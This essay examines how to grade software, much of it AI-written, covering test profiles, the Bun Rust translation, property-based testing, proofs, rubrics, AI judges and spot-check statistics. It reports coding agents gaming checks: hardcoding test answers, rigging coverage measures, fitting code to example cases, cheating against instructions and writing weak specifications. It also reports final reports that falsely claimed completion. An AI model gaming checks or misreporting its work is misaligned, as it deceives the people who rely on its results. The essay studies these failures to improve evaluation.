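A test suite has a profile too, although testers rarely choose it deliberately. If the tests were split equally among the three operations, about 0.84% of them would fail, which doesn't match the failure rate at either office. Similarly, the share of Csmith's programs that Claude's C compiler mistranslated is a failure rate for the mix of programs that Csmith generates. Programmers write a different mix, and nobody has measured the compiler's failure rate on it.

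The profile doesn't account for how much damage each failure does. *Software Reliability Engineering*, a set of slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, points out that defects matter more in code that people use often and in critical code.

The profile is also hard to know before release. The office could count the operations in its old booking program, but a new product has no users yet, and people may change their habits once they have it.

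### "Hello world" does not compile

Programmers traditionally begin with a program that prints "hello world". Within hours of the release of Claude's C compiler, somebody opened the first issue on its public repository, titled "Hello world does not compile". The issue drew more than 200 comments. According to *CCC vs GCC*, the example in the compiler's instructions failed on a fresh installation of Fedora or Ubuntu Linux.

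The compiler failed because its list of folders to search was incomplete. A C program that prints text normally includes `stdio.h`, which needs two other files, `stddef.h` and `stdarg.h`. The C library supplies `stdio.h`, but the compiler has to provide the other two, as glibc's *Compiler features required by the GNU C Library* explains. Claude's compiler looked for them in the folders of an installed copy of GCC. In *Fix #1*, figitaki (2026), a programmer who proposed a repair, found that the list covered only GCC versions 10 to 14. Recent Linux systems came with version 15 or 16, so the compiler reported that the files didn't exist.

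The outside tests on SQLite had worked because their author used Debian with GCC 14.2, the newest version on the list. Carlini's agents presumably also used a machine with one of the listed versions. More tests on that machine would not have exposed the fault, because every test would have found the files.

figitaki's repair adds the missing versions, but the list will be out of date again when GCC 17 arrives. The proposal itself mentions a sturdier solution, which is to detect the installed version. Other users replied that their systems kept the files under different names, or that the repair didn't work on NixOS, another version of Linux. The compiler can pass a test on one day and fail it a year later without anyone changing a line of its code.

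*CCC vs GCC* also contradicts Carlini's report that the compiler could build Linux 6.9. In the outside test, the compiler translated all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but the step that joins them into one program failed with 40,784 errors. The post attributes these errors to malformed records that the compiler produced for two kernel features. Carlini's build may have worked because it used a different set of kernel options, but neither account settles this.

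### When users depend on an accident

Users also write programs and form habits around whatever the software happens to do. Hyrum's Law, a rule from the software engineer Hyrum Wright, says that with enough users "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", regardless of what the developer has promised (quoted by Feathers in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*).

In 2010, for example, a new version of the GNU C Library began to copy some blocks of memory from back to front because this was faster on certain processors. The copying function's specification had always prohibited overlap between the source and the destination. Some overlapping copies had still worked with the old front-to-back order, and Adobe's Flash Player relied on them. People who upgraded Fedora Linux then heard distorted sound on web pages. The new function met its specification, so it would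 have passed any fair test of it.

MirrorCode requires a rebuilt program to reproduce even the original's error messages. Hyrum's Law gives a practical reason for this rule, since somebody may have written a script that searches for those exact words. The rule would make no sense for a new program, because nobody depends on its messages yet. After a few years of use, its accidental behaviour may have become a requirement because users have come to rely on it.

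Feathers notes that developers usually find out quickly when they break something, because people complain. But he adds that users can force a developer to keep behaviour nobody intended.

### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code and includes tools for building and testing it. People download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026, its founder, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, with about 64 copies of the model working at a time. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates the cost at $165,000. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner works for the company that made the model.

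The project had an unusually good way to grade the result because Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked for both versions. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests with nearly 1.39 million checks. After 11 days, the Rust version passed the whole suite on all six supported platforms. Sumner reports that his team did not skip or delete any tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics said the team had altered some tests so that the new version would pass. Both claims could be true, because the team could have altered tests without skipping or deleting any.

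By 8 July, the team knew of 19 regressions in the translated code and had repaired them all. Sumner explains four:

- An instruction that updated a list of files was inside a check that Rust removes from the version users receive. Live reloading of web pages then failed in some projects that used React, a popular library. It worked in the version built for debugging.
- The model left a placeholder where a size setting belonged. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from about 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached.
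- The old version ignored a stray last byte in some text files, but the new one crashed. The team went back to ignoring it.
- One command printed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

The missing instruction is a problem with the environment the software runs in, while the file limit matters only at a certain scale. The stray byte is close to an example of Hyrum's Law, although Sumner doesn't mention a particular program that relied on the old behaviour. He also doesn't say who found each fault. In May, Techzine wrote that users were apparently already reporting faults that the Zig version didn't have.

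Nineteen is a small number for a translation of this size, and Sumner also counted 128 faults in the last Zig version that the Rust version no longer had. But he published both figures six weeks before the stable release, when most users had not yet tried the Rust version.

Real use had also exposed faults in the Zig version that its test suite had not prevented. Prisma, a company that runs its customers' programs on its servers, found that Bun gradually used up memory and that its database connections got stuck after a server was paused and restarted. A script that reproduced a memory problem passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds on the last Zig version, but stayed near 118 megabytes for 4,096 rounds on the Rust version. In Prisma's tests, the Rust version's connections also recovered. A test suite will miss both faults if its tests are too short to reveal a slow leak and never pause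 the server.

### Releasing to a few users first

Many companies release software in stages and use their customers' experience to grade it. They give the new version to a small share of users, monitor crashes and complaints, and either release it to more users or withdraw it.

Releasing a new version to a small share of sessions first limits the damage from common faults but does little to reveal rare ones. Suppose the service with ten million sessions a day starts by sending 1% of them to the new version. A fault that affects one session in a thousand will cause about 100 failures on the first day, instead of the 10,000 a full release would cause. But a one-in-a-million fault will appear only once every ten days on average, so the company would have to wait about a month for a 95% chance of seeing it.

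Bun's release followed a similar path:

1. The team merged the Rust version on 14 May and offered it to volunteers as a "canary", an early release for people willing to try it.
2. From 17 June, Anthropic shipped it inside Claude Code, its coding agent.
3. On 20 August, Bun (2026) announced the stable release, version 1.4.

Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged “bun”*, independently confirmed the second stage. In July, he searched his copy of Claude Code and found the unreleased version number and the names of 563 Rust source files. Probably few Claude Code users knew they were trying out a translated program. Sumner writes that start-up became 10% faster on Linux but otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

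That is good evidence about the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses. However, all those people were running the same application, so even a very large number of sessions had a narrow operational profile. Those sessions were unlikely to reveal the fault in live reloading because they did not involve using Bun to develop React pages.

New faults appeared when the stable release reached people with other needs. Bun's notes for version 1.4.2 list a crash on Linux systems that use musl, a less common C library, and a hang in a package for the chat service Discord. Version 1.4.1 had also introduced a fault that kept programs built with the web framework Elysia from loading. On 10 October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reported another 166 fixed issues. These reports don't show how many users each fault affected, or how many faults came from the translation rather than from features the team was also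 adding.

Judging software by real use takes longer than testing it. The agents took 11 days to pass the test suite, and the stable release came 98 days after that, although the team spent part of that time on new features and older faults. The wait also affected users. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a developer who had moved all his work to Bun, complained of repeatedly missed release dates and the longest gap between stable releases since 2022.

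Monitoring catches some failures better than others. A crash leaves a record that a computer can count, but when a booking app gives two groups the same room, the bookings look like two successful requests. The developer finds out only if one of the groups complains, after both have arrived to use the room.

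## Which ways of grading go beyond hand-picked tests?

A short program can check saved bookings against the rule that no two confirmed bookings of a room may overlap, and find double bookings that nobody has complained about. Before release, a grader can run the software on thousands of inputs that nobody picked by hand and check the resulting bookings against the same rule.

### Rules that must hold for every input

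This method is called property-based testing. The tester supplies a rule that must hold for every permitted input (the property) and a generator that produces random inputs. On the booking page, it works like this:

1. The tester writes the rule. Two bookings of the same room overlap if each starts before the other ends, and no two confirmed bookings may do so.
2. The tester writes a generator that produces random series of booking requests.
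3. The testing tool sends one series after another to the page and checks the rule after every request.
4. If the page breaks the rule, the tool shrinks the series. It removes requests and simplifies times for as long as the failure persists. A failing series of 40 requests might shrink to two, one for 9:00 to 10:00 and one for 9:30 to 10:00.

A carelessly written generator can make the test almost useless. On the faulty page that compares only start times, two random requests for the same room on the same day will expose the fault about 60% of the time. If the generator also picks one of ten rooms and one of 250 working days for each request, a pair will expose it only about once in 4,200 attempts.

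The rule is also too weak, because a page that refuses every booking satisfies it. Such a page never has overlapping bookings, so it would pass a test of millions of random requests. The tester can add a second rule, that the page must accept any request for a free slot. A page could still satisfy both rules by deleting the old booking whenever a new one clashes with it, so the tester needs a third rule, that a confirmed booking stays until somebody cancels it. Together, the three rules determine which requests the page should accept, but they don't cover the refusal message or the folding wall between Rooms 7 and 8.

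A metamorphic rule relates the results of two or more runs, so it is useful when nobody knows the right answer to any of them. For example, sin(π − x) must equal sin(x). An engineer who can't say what stress a bridge will bear can still check that a mirror image of the bridge, with mirrored loads, gives mirrored stresses. These rules can also be too weak, since a sine function that always returns zero passes the sine rule.

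In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent look for rules in the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, then test whether the code followed them. The agent used Claude Opus 4.1 and produced 984 bug reports for about $5,500. The researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 56% valid and 32% worth reporting. One report showed that NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes drew negative numbers from a distribution that doesn't allow them. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

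Other reports were wrong because the agent checked the code against a mistaken rule. For example, it assumed that a function that finds the date of Easter should always return a Sunday, and reported a bug when it didn't. The maintainers replied that the function was working as intended because it supports different calendar systems, though they agreed that this was confusing.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many known faults agents can find this way. The researchers put 365 faults into 40 Python libraries, choosing only faults that the libraries' own tests missed. Models told to use property-based testing found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the faults. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% with that instruction, but without it, the model stopped after exposing a single fault in a library.

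These percentages don't apply to bugs in general, because Jing and colleagues included only faults that the method can reach. They note that it can't reach many real bugs, such as errors in how a page looks and failures that depend on the state of a database or the order of network messages. A generator that sends one request at a time would also never make Anna's and Ben's requests for Room 4 collide.

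### Comparison with another program

A reference program settles details that a few rules leave open, including the exact wording of a message. But any mistakes in the program also become part of the expected answer. If the office's old booking program counts three hours for a four-hour booking on the night the clocks go back, a new page that correctly counts four will fail.

Yang and colleagues point out that because ProgramBench checks only inputs and outputs, a rebuilt program could pass while running orders of magnitude more slowly than the original.

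Most new software has no reference program, but a programmer can sometimes write a small one. For the booking page, a few lines of code could keep a list of accepted bookings and refuse any request that overlaps one of them. Without a web page or database, this program can check the real page's decisions on millions of requests. But it does little to catch misunderstandings. If the same programmer writes both and mistakenly believes that a meeting can't start at the moment another ends, both will refuse back-to-back meetings and the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

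Comparison can also raise false alarms. Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026), in *XLA from the Trenches*, describe this problem at Google, whose XLA compiler turns AI models into instructions for the company's own chips. XLA has nearly 200,000 test cases, but some bugs still escaped, including ones that silently produced wrong numbers. The team therefore ran random programs on the chips and compared the results with those of a reference. At first, the comparison produced far more false alarms than real bugs, for three main reasons:

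- **Invalid inputs.** The random inputs included negative numbers for operations that take a square root. The result is the special value "not a number", which doesn't equal itself, so two programs that both returned it appeared to disagree.
- **Unused memory.** Some comparisons included memory that the program had never written to and that could contain anything.
- **Rounding.** Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In a common 32-bit format for decimal numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

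The team now works backwards through each calculation to find a safe range for its inputs, and compares only the memory the program writes to. It also made the reference imitate the chips' approximations. Allowing small differences between results accounts for much of the rounding, but too wide a margin would hide real errors.

Cano and colleagues write that even a 5% false-positive rate is fatal, because engineers who waste hours on false alarms soon ignore later alarms. If 5% of comparisons raised a false alarm and one in a thousand revealed a real bug, engineers would investigate about 50 false alarms for each real bug.

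The improved system has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs. Some engineers had doubted that faults in unusual compiler settings mattered. In one case, the system flagged a fault, but the team had not yet fixed it when it reached a customer a few days later, and the customer's evaluation results became 100 times worse.

### What a proof proves

Testing covers a finite sample of inputs, however good the generator is. A formal proof can cover all of them. The programmer writes the specification as logical statements, and a tool such as Dafny or Lean checks that the code must satisfy them. The proof that the booking page never creates an overlap has two parts:

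1. The empty calendar contains no overlapping bookings.
2. If a calendar contains no overlapping bookings, it still contains none after the page handles one more request.

Together they cover every possible series of requests without anyone having to run one. But this proof also works for the page that refuses every booking, and is easier there because the calendar never changes.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, a proof shows that the code meets the specification S, but not that S gives the office what it needs. The proof would still be valid even for a building with a folding wall. It also doesn't cover the unverified code around the proven part, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs they reported.

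AI models have become fairly good at writing code along with a proof that it meets a formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 12,504 such specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. Current models probably do better.

In that benchmark, the models receive the specification. A model that also has to write the specification can make its own task easier. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this on 1,403 C programs. Incorrect programs could pass verification because the model wrote a specification that was too weak, or one that described what the faulty code did instead of what it should have done. Better prompts didn't fully solve the problem. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal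 Specifications* (2026) reports that many of the checks models inserted into programs held for the correct program but were too weak to reject faulty variants.

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) therefore treats "verified" as three separate properties: the tool accepts the proof, the proven code is tied to the intended specification, and the specification means the same thing as the requirement. A computer can check the first two, but for the third, someone has to compare a formal statement with what people want. The office had the same difficulty when it wrote its specification in English.

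### Grading by rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or an AI model checks one at a time. It can cover things that are hard to express as a test, such as whether an agent warned its user about a risk.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to grade agents on 60 tasks written by senior engineers. The agent receives a vague request, such as "Make this faster", and never sees the rubric, which typically has 22 criteria. An AI model grades each attempt by reading the record of what the agent did and by inspecting and running the code. It treats test results only as evidence. An attempt passes if it meets every criterion in the two highest severity levels. More than half of these criteria concern something other than whether the code works.

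In one task, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split a donation between several organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app already had this feature, so the maintainers would have two versions to look after. The rubric covered whether the agent had pointed this out. The best model on the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of its attempts.

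Rubrics of this kind take a lot of work, because each one applies to a single task and requires an expert who knows the program. The task writers also wrote background notes for the grader that cite particular lines of code. Like a test suite, a rubric covers only what its author thought of.

### How often AI judges agree with people

To check the grading, Heiner and colleagues compared three AI models with a software engineer on 293 verdicts. Each model agreed with the engineer on 85% or 86% of them, and a second engineer agreed on 85%. These figures probably overstate how well they would agree independently, since the engineers saw the models' verdict first whenever all three models agreed. The verdicts also came from only five tasks, and the model that grades the benchmark was not one of the three.

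A high percentage can also be misleading for another reason, which Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, illustrates with an example. Suppose two judges each pass 90 of 100 programs. They agree on 85 passes and 5 fails, so they agree 90% of the time. But two judges who passed 90% of programs at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is

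κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

Three other comparisons cover different kinds of work. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two web pages was better. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) compared an AI grader with two instructors on programming homework from five students. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compared AI judges with people on user experience (how pleasant and easy a product is to use).

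| What they judged | AI model and people | People with each other | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single criteria in engineering tasks | 85–86% | 85% | Raw agreement |
| The better of two web pages | 70.3% (best model) | 84.6% | Raw agreement |
| Programming homework | 0.84–0.87 | 0.77 | Kappa |
| User experience | 0.48–0.59 | 0.72 | Kappa |

The AI judges did about as well as people on narrow questions but worse on overall quality and appearance. *WebMMU* (2025) found the same contrast within one benchmark. Experts upheld 91% of an AI judge's verdicts on edits to web code, but the judge's scores for layout, spacing and alignment correlated only weakly to moderately with people's (0.33 to 0.46).

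Human judgment is not always reliable either. When two of the researchers behind the Python bug reports independently judged which ones were valid and worth reporting, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.31.

Rubrics help judges agree. In *PrismaCoder* (2026), agreement between AI models and people on 100 code samples rose from 0.30–0.51 to 0.86–0.92 (on a scale similar to kappa) when they used a rubric instead of giving one overall score. But a rubric tells the models and the people what to look for, so they can agree closely even if it leaves out something important.

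Li and colleagues also examined why AI judges made mistakes. One task required a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration". A page labelled the row "Presentation", and the AI judges rejected it even though their instructions allowed different wording. This is a false fail, like the one over the words "Room not free".

When GPT-4.1 judged pages by reading only their code, 28% of the features it reported as working did not work. An agent that clicked through the pages made this mistake less often (18%), but it failed to recognise 30% of the working features, partly because it had trouble operating the pages. Both models date from 2025, so newer judges may make fewer of these mistakes.

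Running the same judge again is a poor check on its grades, because a judge that misapplies a criterion can repeat the same error every time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times, and its grades agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.983.

### Nine judges and a question about cheating

Using several different judges shows how often they disagree. In a side experiment with ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues gave agents internet access but told them not to cheat. Nine AI judges from three model families then read the record of each run and decided whether the agent had looked up the original source code or submitted a wrapper around the original program. For the three stronger models tested, a majority of judges found cheating in 20% to 36% of tasks, but the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks.

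The judges were deciding whether an agent had broken the rules, not whether its program was correct, so the result isn't an error rate for AI judges of software. It also doesn't mean that each judge was unreliable. If one dissenting vote out of nine counts as a disagreement, judges who each made independent mistakes in 5.5% to 9% of cases would disagree this often. Still, Yang and colleagues concluded that they couldn't detect cheating reliably, so they blocked internet access in the main benchmark.

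### Checks that pull in opposite directions

Regehr argues that coding agents can't be trusted with any quality that nobody checks, so developers should give them as many automatic checks as possible. But an agent can often satisfy a single check without doing the job. He has seen agents leave out inconvenient benchmarks, rig the measurement of how much code the tests run, and write the answers to particular tests into the program.

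Regehr's remedy is to combine checks that catch opposite faults. He tried this with a part of a compiler that works out facts about a number before the program runs. For example, if two numbers are even, their sum must be even. One check tested whether the code ever reported a false fact (soundness), and the other measured how many facts it found (precision). Either check alone is easy to satisfy, because code can be sound by reporting nothing, or precise by reporting facts that may be false. With both checks, OpenAI's Codex wrote better versions than any Regehr had seen in a real compiler or in his own group's research.

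Two of the rules for the booking page work together in the same way. A page could satisfy the rule against overlaps by refusing every booking, or the rule about free slots by accepting every booking, but it has to check the calendar to satisfy both.

Opposing checks still leave an agent free in every respect they don't measure. Codex's versions were sometimes very long, because nothing limited their length. A limit on length is easy to add, but Regehr lists several qualities for which he knows no good automatic check:

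- **Architecture.** An agent built JustHTML, a program for reading web pages, by working through a large existing test suite. It ended up with a structure that was hard to develop further, and the human author had to guide it through a reorganisation.
- **Duplication and needless complexity.** An agent once gave Regehr an elaborate system for coordinating parallel work in a program that did only one thing at a time.
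- **Interface polish.** Agents are not good at understanding images, and he thinks that a person generally has to supervise this part.
- **Much of security.** Random inputs reveal many security faults, but they may not reveal that a programmer has misused an encryption function.

Rubrics have made some progress on the second item since he wrote this in March 2026. The criterion about the donation feature catches this kind of duplication, but only because the engineer who wrote it knew that the feature existed. The weak agreement on layout and user experience supports his view of interface polish.

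Security poses a similar problem to duplication. Heiner and colleagues give the example of a password manager that has every feature the user requested but displays the saved passwords in plain text. A grader could check for this in a few seconds, but only if someone has thought to look for it.

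## When is a spot check enough?

Most people who receive a new program try it a few times and see whether anything goes wrong. This is a spot check, a grade based on trying a few inputs or looking at a small part of the result. It takes minutes and is enough for some software. A short calculation shows how much a spot check reveals, but the assumptions behind it often fail.

### The chance of finding a failure

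Suppose a program gives wrong results on a share p of its inputs, and a grader tries k inputs chosen at random. Each check comes out right with probability 1 − p, so all k come out right with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

Claude's C compiler originally mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one random generator, Csmith, and 5 of 101 from another, YARPGen. The table shows what 20 checks would achieve at those rates and at some lower ones:

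| Share of inputs that fail | Chance that 20 checks find a failure | Checks for a 95% chance (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 in 101 | 95% | 20 |
| 5 in 101 | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 30,000 |

Twenty checks will usually expose a program that fails often, but they will probably miss rare failures. This makes a spot check that finds no failures harder to interpret than one that finds some.

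### The rule of three

Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations without a serious complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients had the complication, the surgeon can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 3/n.

The rule comes from the formula above. The largest risk p that would still produce n clean results 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. Eypasch gives the rule for n above 30, but it is already close at 20, where it gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%. He applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The results were compatible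 with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

After the last of his 11 repairs to Claude's compiler, Regehr ran about 200,000 programs from each of two generators, Csmith and YARPGen, without a miscompilation. By the rule of three, the failure rate for each generator's programs is below 0.0015%, or about one program in 67,000. This limit doesn't apply to other programs. Earlier runs don't count because they tested a different version of the compiler.

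A tester who accepts a program despite some failures needs more test runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing control programs that learn by trial and error, gives the number of runs needed to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%: 45 if none fails, 77 if one does, 105 if two do and 132 if three do.

The limit 3/n is an upper limit on the failure rate, though it is easy to mistake for an estimate. Twenty clean checks of the booking page can't rule out a 15% failure rate, but they don't show that 15% of bookings will fail. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that such cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. They recommend combining the result with what is already known, to give a candid estimate rather than a conservative one.

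For example, suppose that half of an agent's past programs were sound and the other half failed on 10% of inputs. If a new program passes 20 checks, the chance that it is bad falls from 50% to 11%. If the bad programs failed on just 1% of inputs, the chance would fall only to 45%.

### A million years of testing

For software that controls an aircraft or a nuclear reactor, even a very small p is too large. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how much testing it would take to verify a typical requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for a single failure to 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

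They considered two ways around this, and found that neither works:

- Testers can repair each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, as testers removed six bugs from a program, its failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But later bugs are rarer, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.
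- Three teams can write separate versions of the program that vote on each result. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. To show that joint failures are rare enough, a tester would have to measure them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

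Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can try one in a tenth of a second, testing it to the same requirement takes about 1.3 years. A flight control system gets at least ten inputs a second, so the probability of failure on each one can be at most 2.8 × 10^−15.

Computers have become much faster and cheaper since 1993. A thousand machines that each simulated a million inputs a second could produce enough clean results for the rule of three in under two weeks. But something would have to judge about 10^15 outputs at that speed, and the limit would hold only for flights like the simulated ones. The argument also concerns only what testing can show, so a program may well be that reliable, and a proof or a good design process may give other reasons to think so.

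Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. The safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends testing the most critical systems with random inputs. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also acknowledges that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

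### Checks that don't resemble real use

The formula assumes that the grader draws inputs at random from those the program will receive in use. But people who try out a new booking page tend to book a single meeting for the next day, then do it again with another room. Twenty such bookings repeat nearly the same check, and give little evidence of how the page handles the weekly meetings that another office mostly books. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution of real operation, so adding them up doesn't give a valid failure rate.

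The test environment also has to match the place of use, as people discovered when they tried Claude's compiler alongside a newer version of GCC. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives similar statistical limits for AI agents, but cautions that they hold only under assumptions the audits don't test, including that results carry over from the test to the place of use.

A grader who knows where programs tend to break can do much better than random choice. With half-hour slots, the page that wrongly refuses back-to-back meetings fails on 6.6% of pairs of bookings, so 20 random pairs would reveal the fault 75% of the time. If the page accepts times to the minute, 20 random pairs would reveal it only 5% of the time. A grader who thinks to try a meeting that starts at 11:00 after one that ends at 11:00 will find it on the first attempt. But the rule of three doesn't apply when hand-picked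 checks all succeed, because it requires random checks.

### Errors that the grader doesn't notice

If a grader recognises only a share d of the wrong outputs, the chance of finding a failure falls to

1 − (1 − p × d)^k

If the failure rate is 10%, 20 checks have an 88% chance of finding a failure when the grader notices every error, but only an 18% chance when the grader notices one in ten. The rule of three normally puts the failure rate below 3/n, with 95% confidence, after n clean checks. If the grader notices only a fraction d of errors, that bound becomes 3/(n × d), so 300 clean checks by a grader who notices one error in ten would put the failure rate below 10% instead of 1%. More checks don't help if the grader can't notice any of the errors.

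This is a common problem with software that calculates, because a wrong number usually looks no different from a right one.

### Software built around the checks

The calculation also assumes that the program would behave the same way whether or not its author knew the checks. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the author knows some of them. It gave coding agents 25 tasks that involved building or improving other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific papers or one that answers questions about a database.

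1. The coding agent receives written requirements and a few example cases. There are two examples in each of the 20 tasks that involve building a new agent or adding features to an existing one.
2. It can submit several versions. Each time, it gets scores and feedback on the example cases only.
3. At the end, Wang and colleagues freeze the program and run it on new cases, six for each of those 20 tasks. These also cover parts of the requirements that the examples leave out.
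4. An AI judge grades each run from 0 to 100 with a rubric based on the requirements. A program that crashes or runs out of time gets zero.

Eleven of the 50 attempts to build a new agent ended with at least 90 points on the example cases but averaged 9.9 on the new cases. For the database task, the model Qwen3.6 wrote a 2,073-line script that looked for phrases from the two examples and ran queries written for them. The script scored 96 points on those examples and failed all six new cases. In five of them, it stopped after a hundredth of a second because it didn't recognise the request.

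The gap only partly measures overfitting, which is when a program suits the cases its author saw but not the wider task. The new cases were deliberately different, and many programs crashed. The other five tasks are a fairer comparison because both sets of cases came from the same pool. In those tasks, the coding agents had to improve a working program, and the versions chosen for grading gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the new ones. Wang and colleagues found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of these 25 attempts, and in 13 of the 33 attempts that delivered a program with added features.

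Part of the gap can arise without any special code, because the benchmark picks the version with the highest score on the visible cases. If five equally good versions each had a 50% chance of solving each of 20 visible cases, and the results were independent, luck would raise the best score to about 63% on average. That version would still solve only about half of new cases.

The 1.8 is quite uncertain because the five models didn't include the strongest ones available in October 2026, each model built every program only once, and scores varied a lot when the same program was run again. The failures among programs that had scored at least 90 are much harder to explain by chance.

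The grade has to come from cases builders haven't seen, but hiding every example would be a poor remedy because builders need some to understand the job. In a smaller experiment with two tasks, average scores on the new cases rose by 34 points on one task and 29 on the other when the agent received two examples instead of none. Two more examples brought no further gain.

Reading the code would not have replaced running it. An AI judge read the source code of all 50 newly built agents without running them. Excluding Qwen3.6, which did worst on both measures, the programs that scored zero on the new cases got 44.2 points for their code, and the rest got 45.8. The coding agents' reports were somewhat more informative. Nine of the 40 final reports that described the work as complete contradicted the agents' own records, while none of the 21 that mentioned unfinished work did.

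### Conditions for relying on a spot check

A spot check is adequate if these five conditions hold:

- Faults show on many inputs. Twenty checks can find a fault that affects one input in seven, but not one that affects one in a thousand.
- The parts of the program are independent. A grader can then try each part once, without testing combinations.
- Errors are visible, so that the grader notices a wrong result without calculating the right one.
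- Failures are cheap and reversible.
- The author of the program can't predict the checks.

The fourth condition determines how small p needs to be. If people will use a program N times and each failure costs c, then after n clean random checks the expected damage is at most about 3 × N × c / n, with 95% confidence. Suppose a booking page handles 20,000 bookings a year and a failed booking wastes $10 of somebody's time. After 300 clean checks, the limit is $2,000 a year. For a payment service that handles a million payments a year and loses $50 per failure, the limit after 300 clean checks is $500,000 a year.

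This calculation only makes sense if each failure does little enough harm that the losses can be added up, not when a single failure could bankrupt the company or injure someone.

### Four tasks

| | One-off data conversion | Static web page | Booking page | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults show on many inputs | Mostly | Yes | Some do | Often not |
| Parts are independent | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
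| Errors are visible | Next to the original | Mostly | Double bookings are not | Often not |
| Failures are cheap and reversible | Yes, if the old data survive | Yes | Usually | No |
| Checks are unpredictable | Yes, if drawn afterwards | Hardly matters | Only if hidden | Only if hidden |

Suppose the office moves 5,000 bookings from its old program to the new one. A common mistake is to swap the day and the month, which changes a valid date into another valid date on 132 days of the year. If the bookings are spread evenly, 36% of them will be wrong, and comparing ten random records with the originals will reveal this 99% of the time. Sixty comparisons would have only a 6% chance of finding a fault that affects just the five bookings made by people with an apostrophe in their names. A computer can count the records and add up the booked hours in both programs, which would reveal missing bookings.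 All the inputs are known in advance, so the grader doesn't have to guess what real use will look like. A spot check is enough here if the office keeps the old data for a while, but it would not be enough if the office planned to use the same script on another company's bookings.

A few minutes are enough to check most of a static web page, such as one with the office's address and opening hours, because it shows everybody the same content. A grader can open it on a phone and a computer, click every link and compare the facts with a reliable source, which matters because a wrong phone number looks as plausible as the right one. Anyone who spots a mistake later can correct it. However, a sighted grader may not notice that a screen reader can't read the page aloud.

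A spot check of the booking page can show whether the layout is clear and an ordinary booking works, but it can't rule out double bookings, which may require an unusual pair of times or two requests within a few milliseconds. Checking for those takes property-based testing that includes simultaneous requests. A small office might reasonably skip this testing, keep a paper calendar for the first month and accept an occasional double booking.

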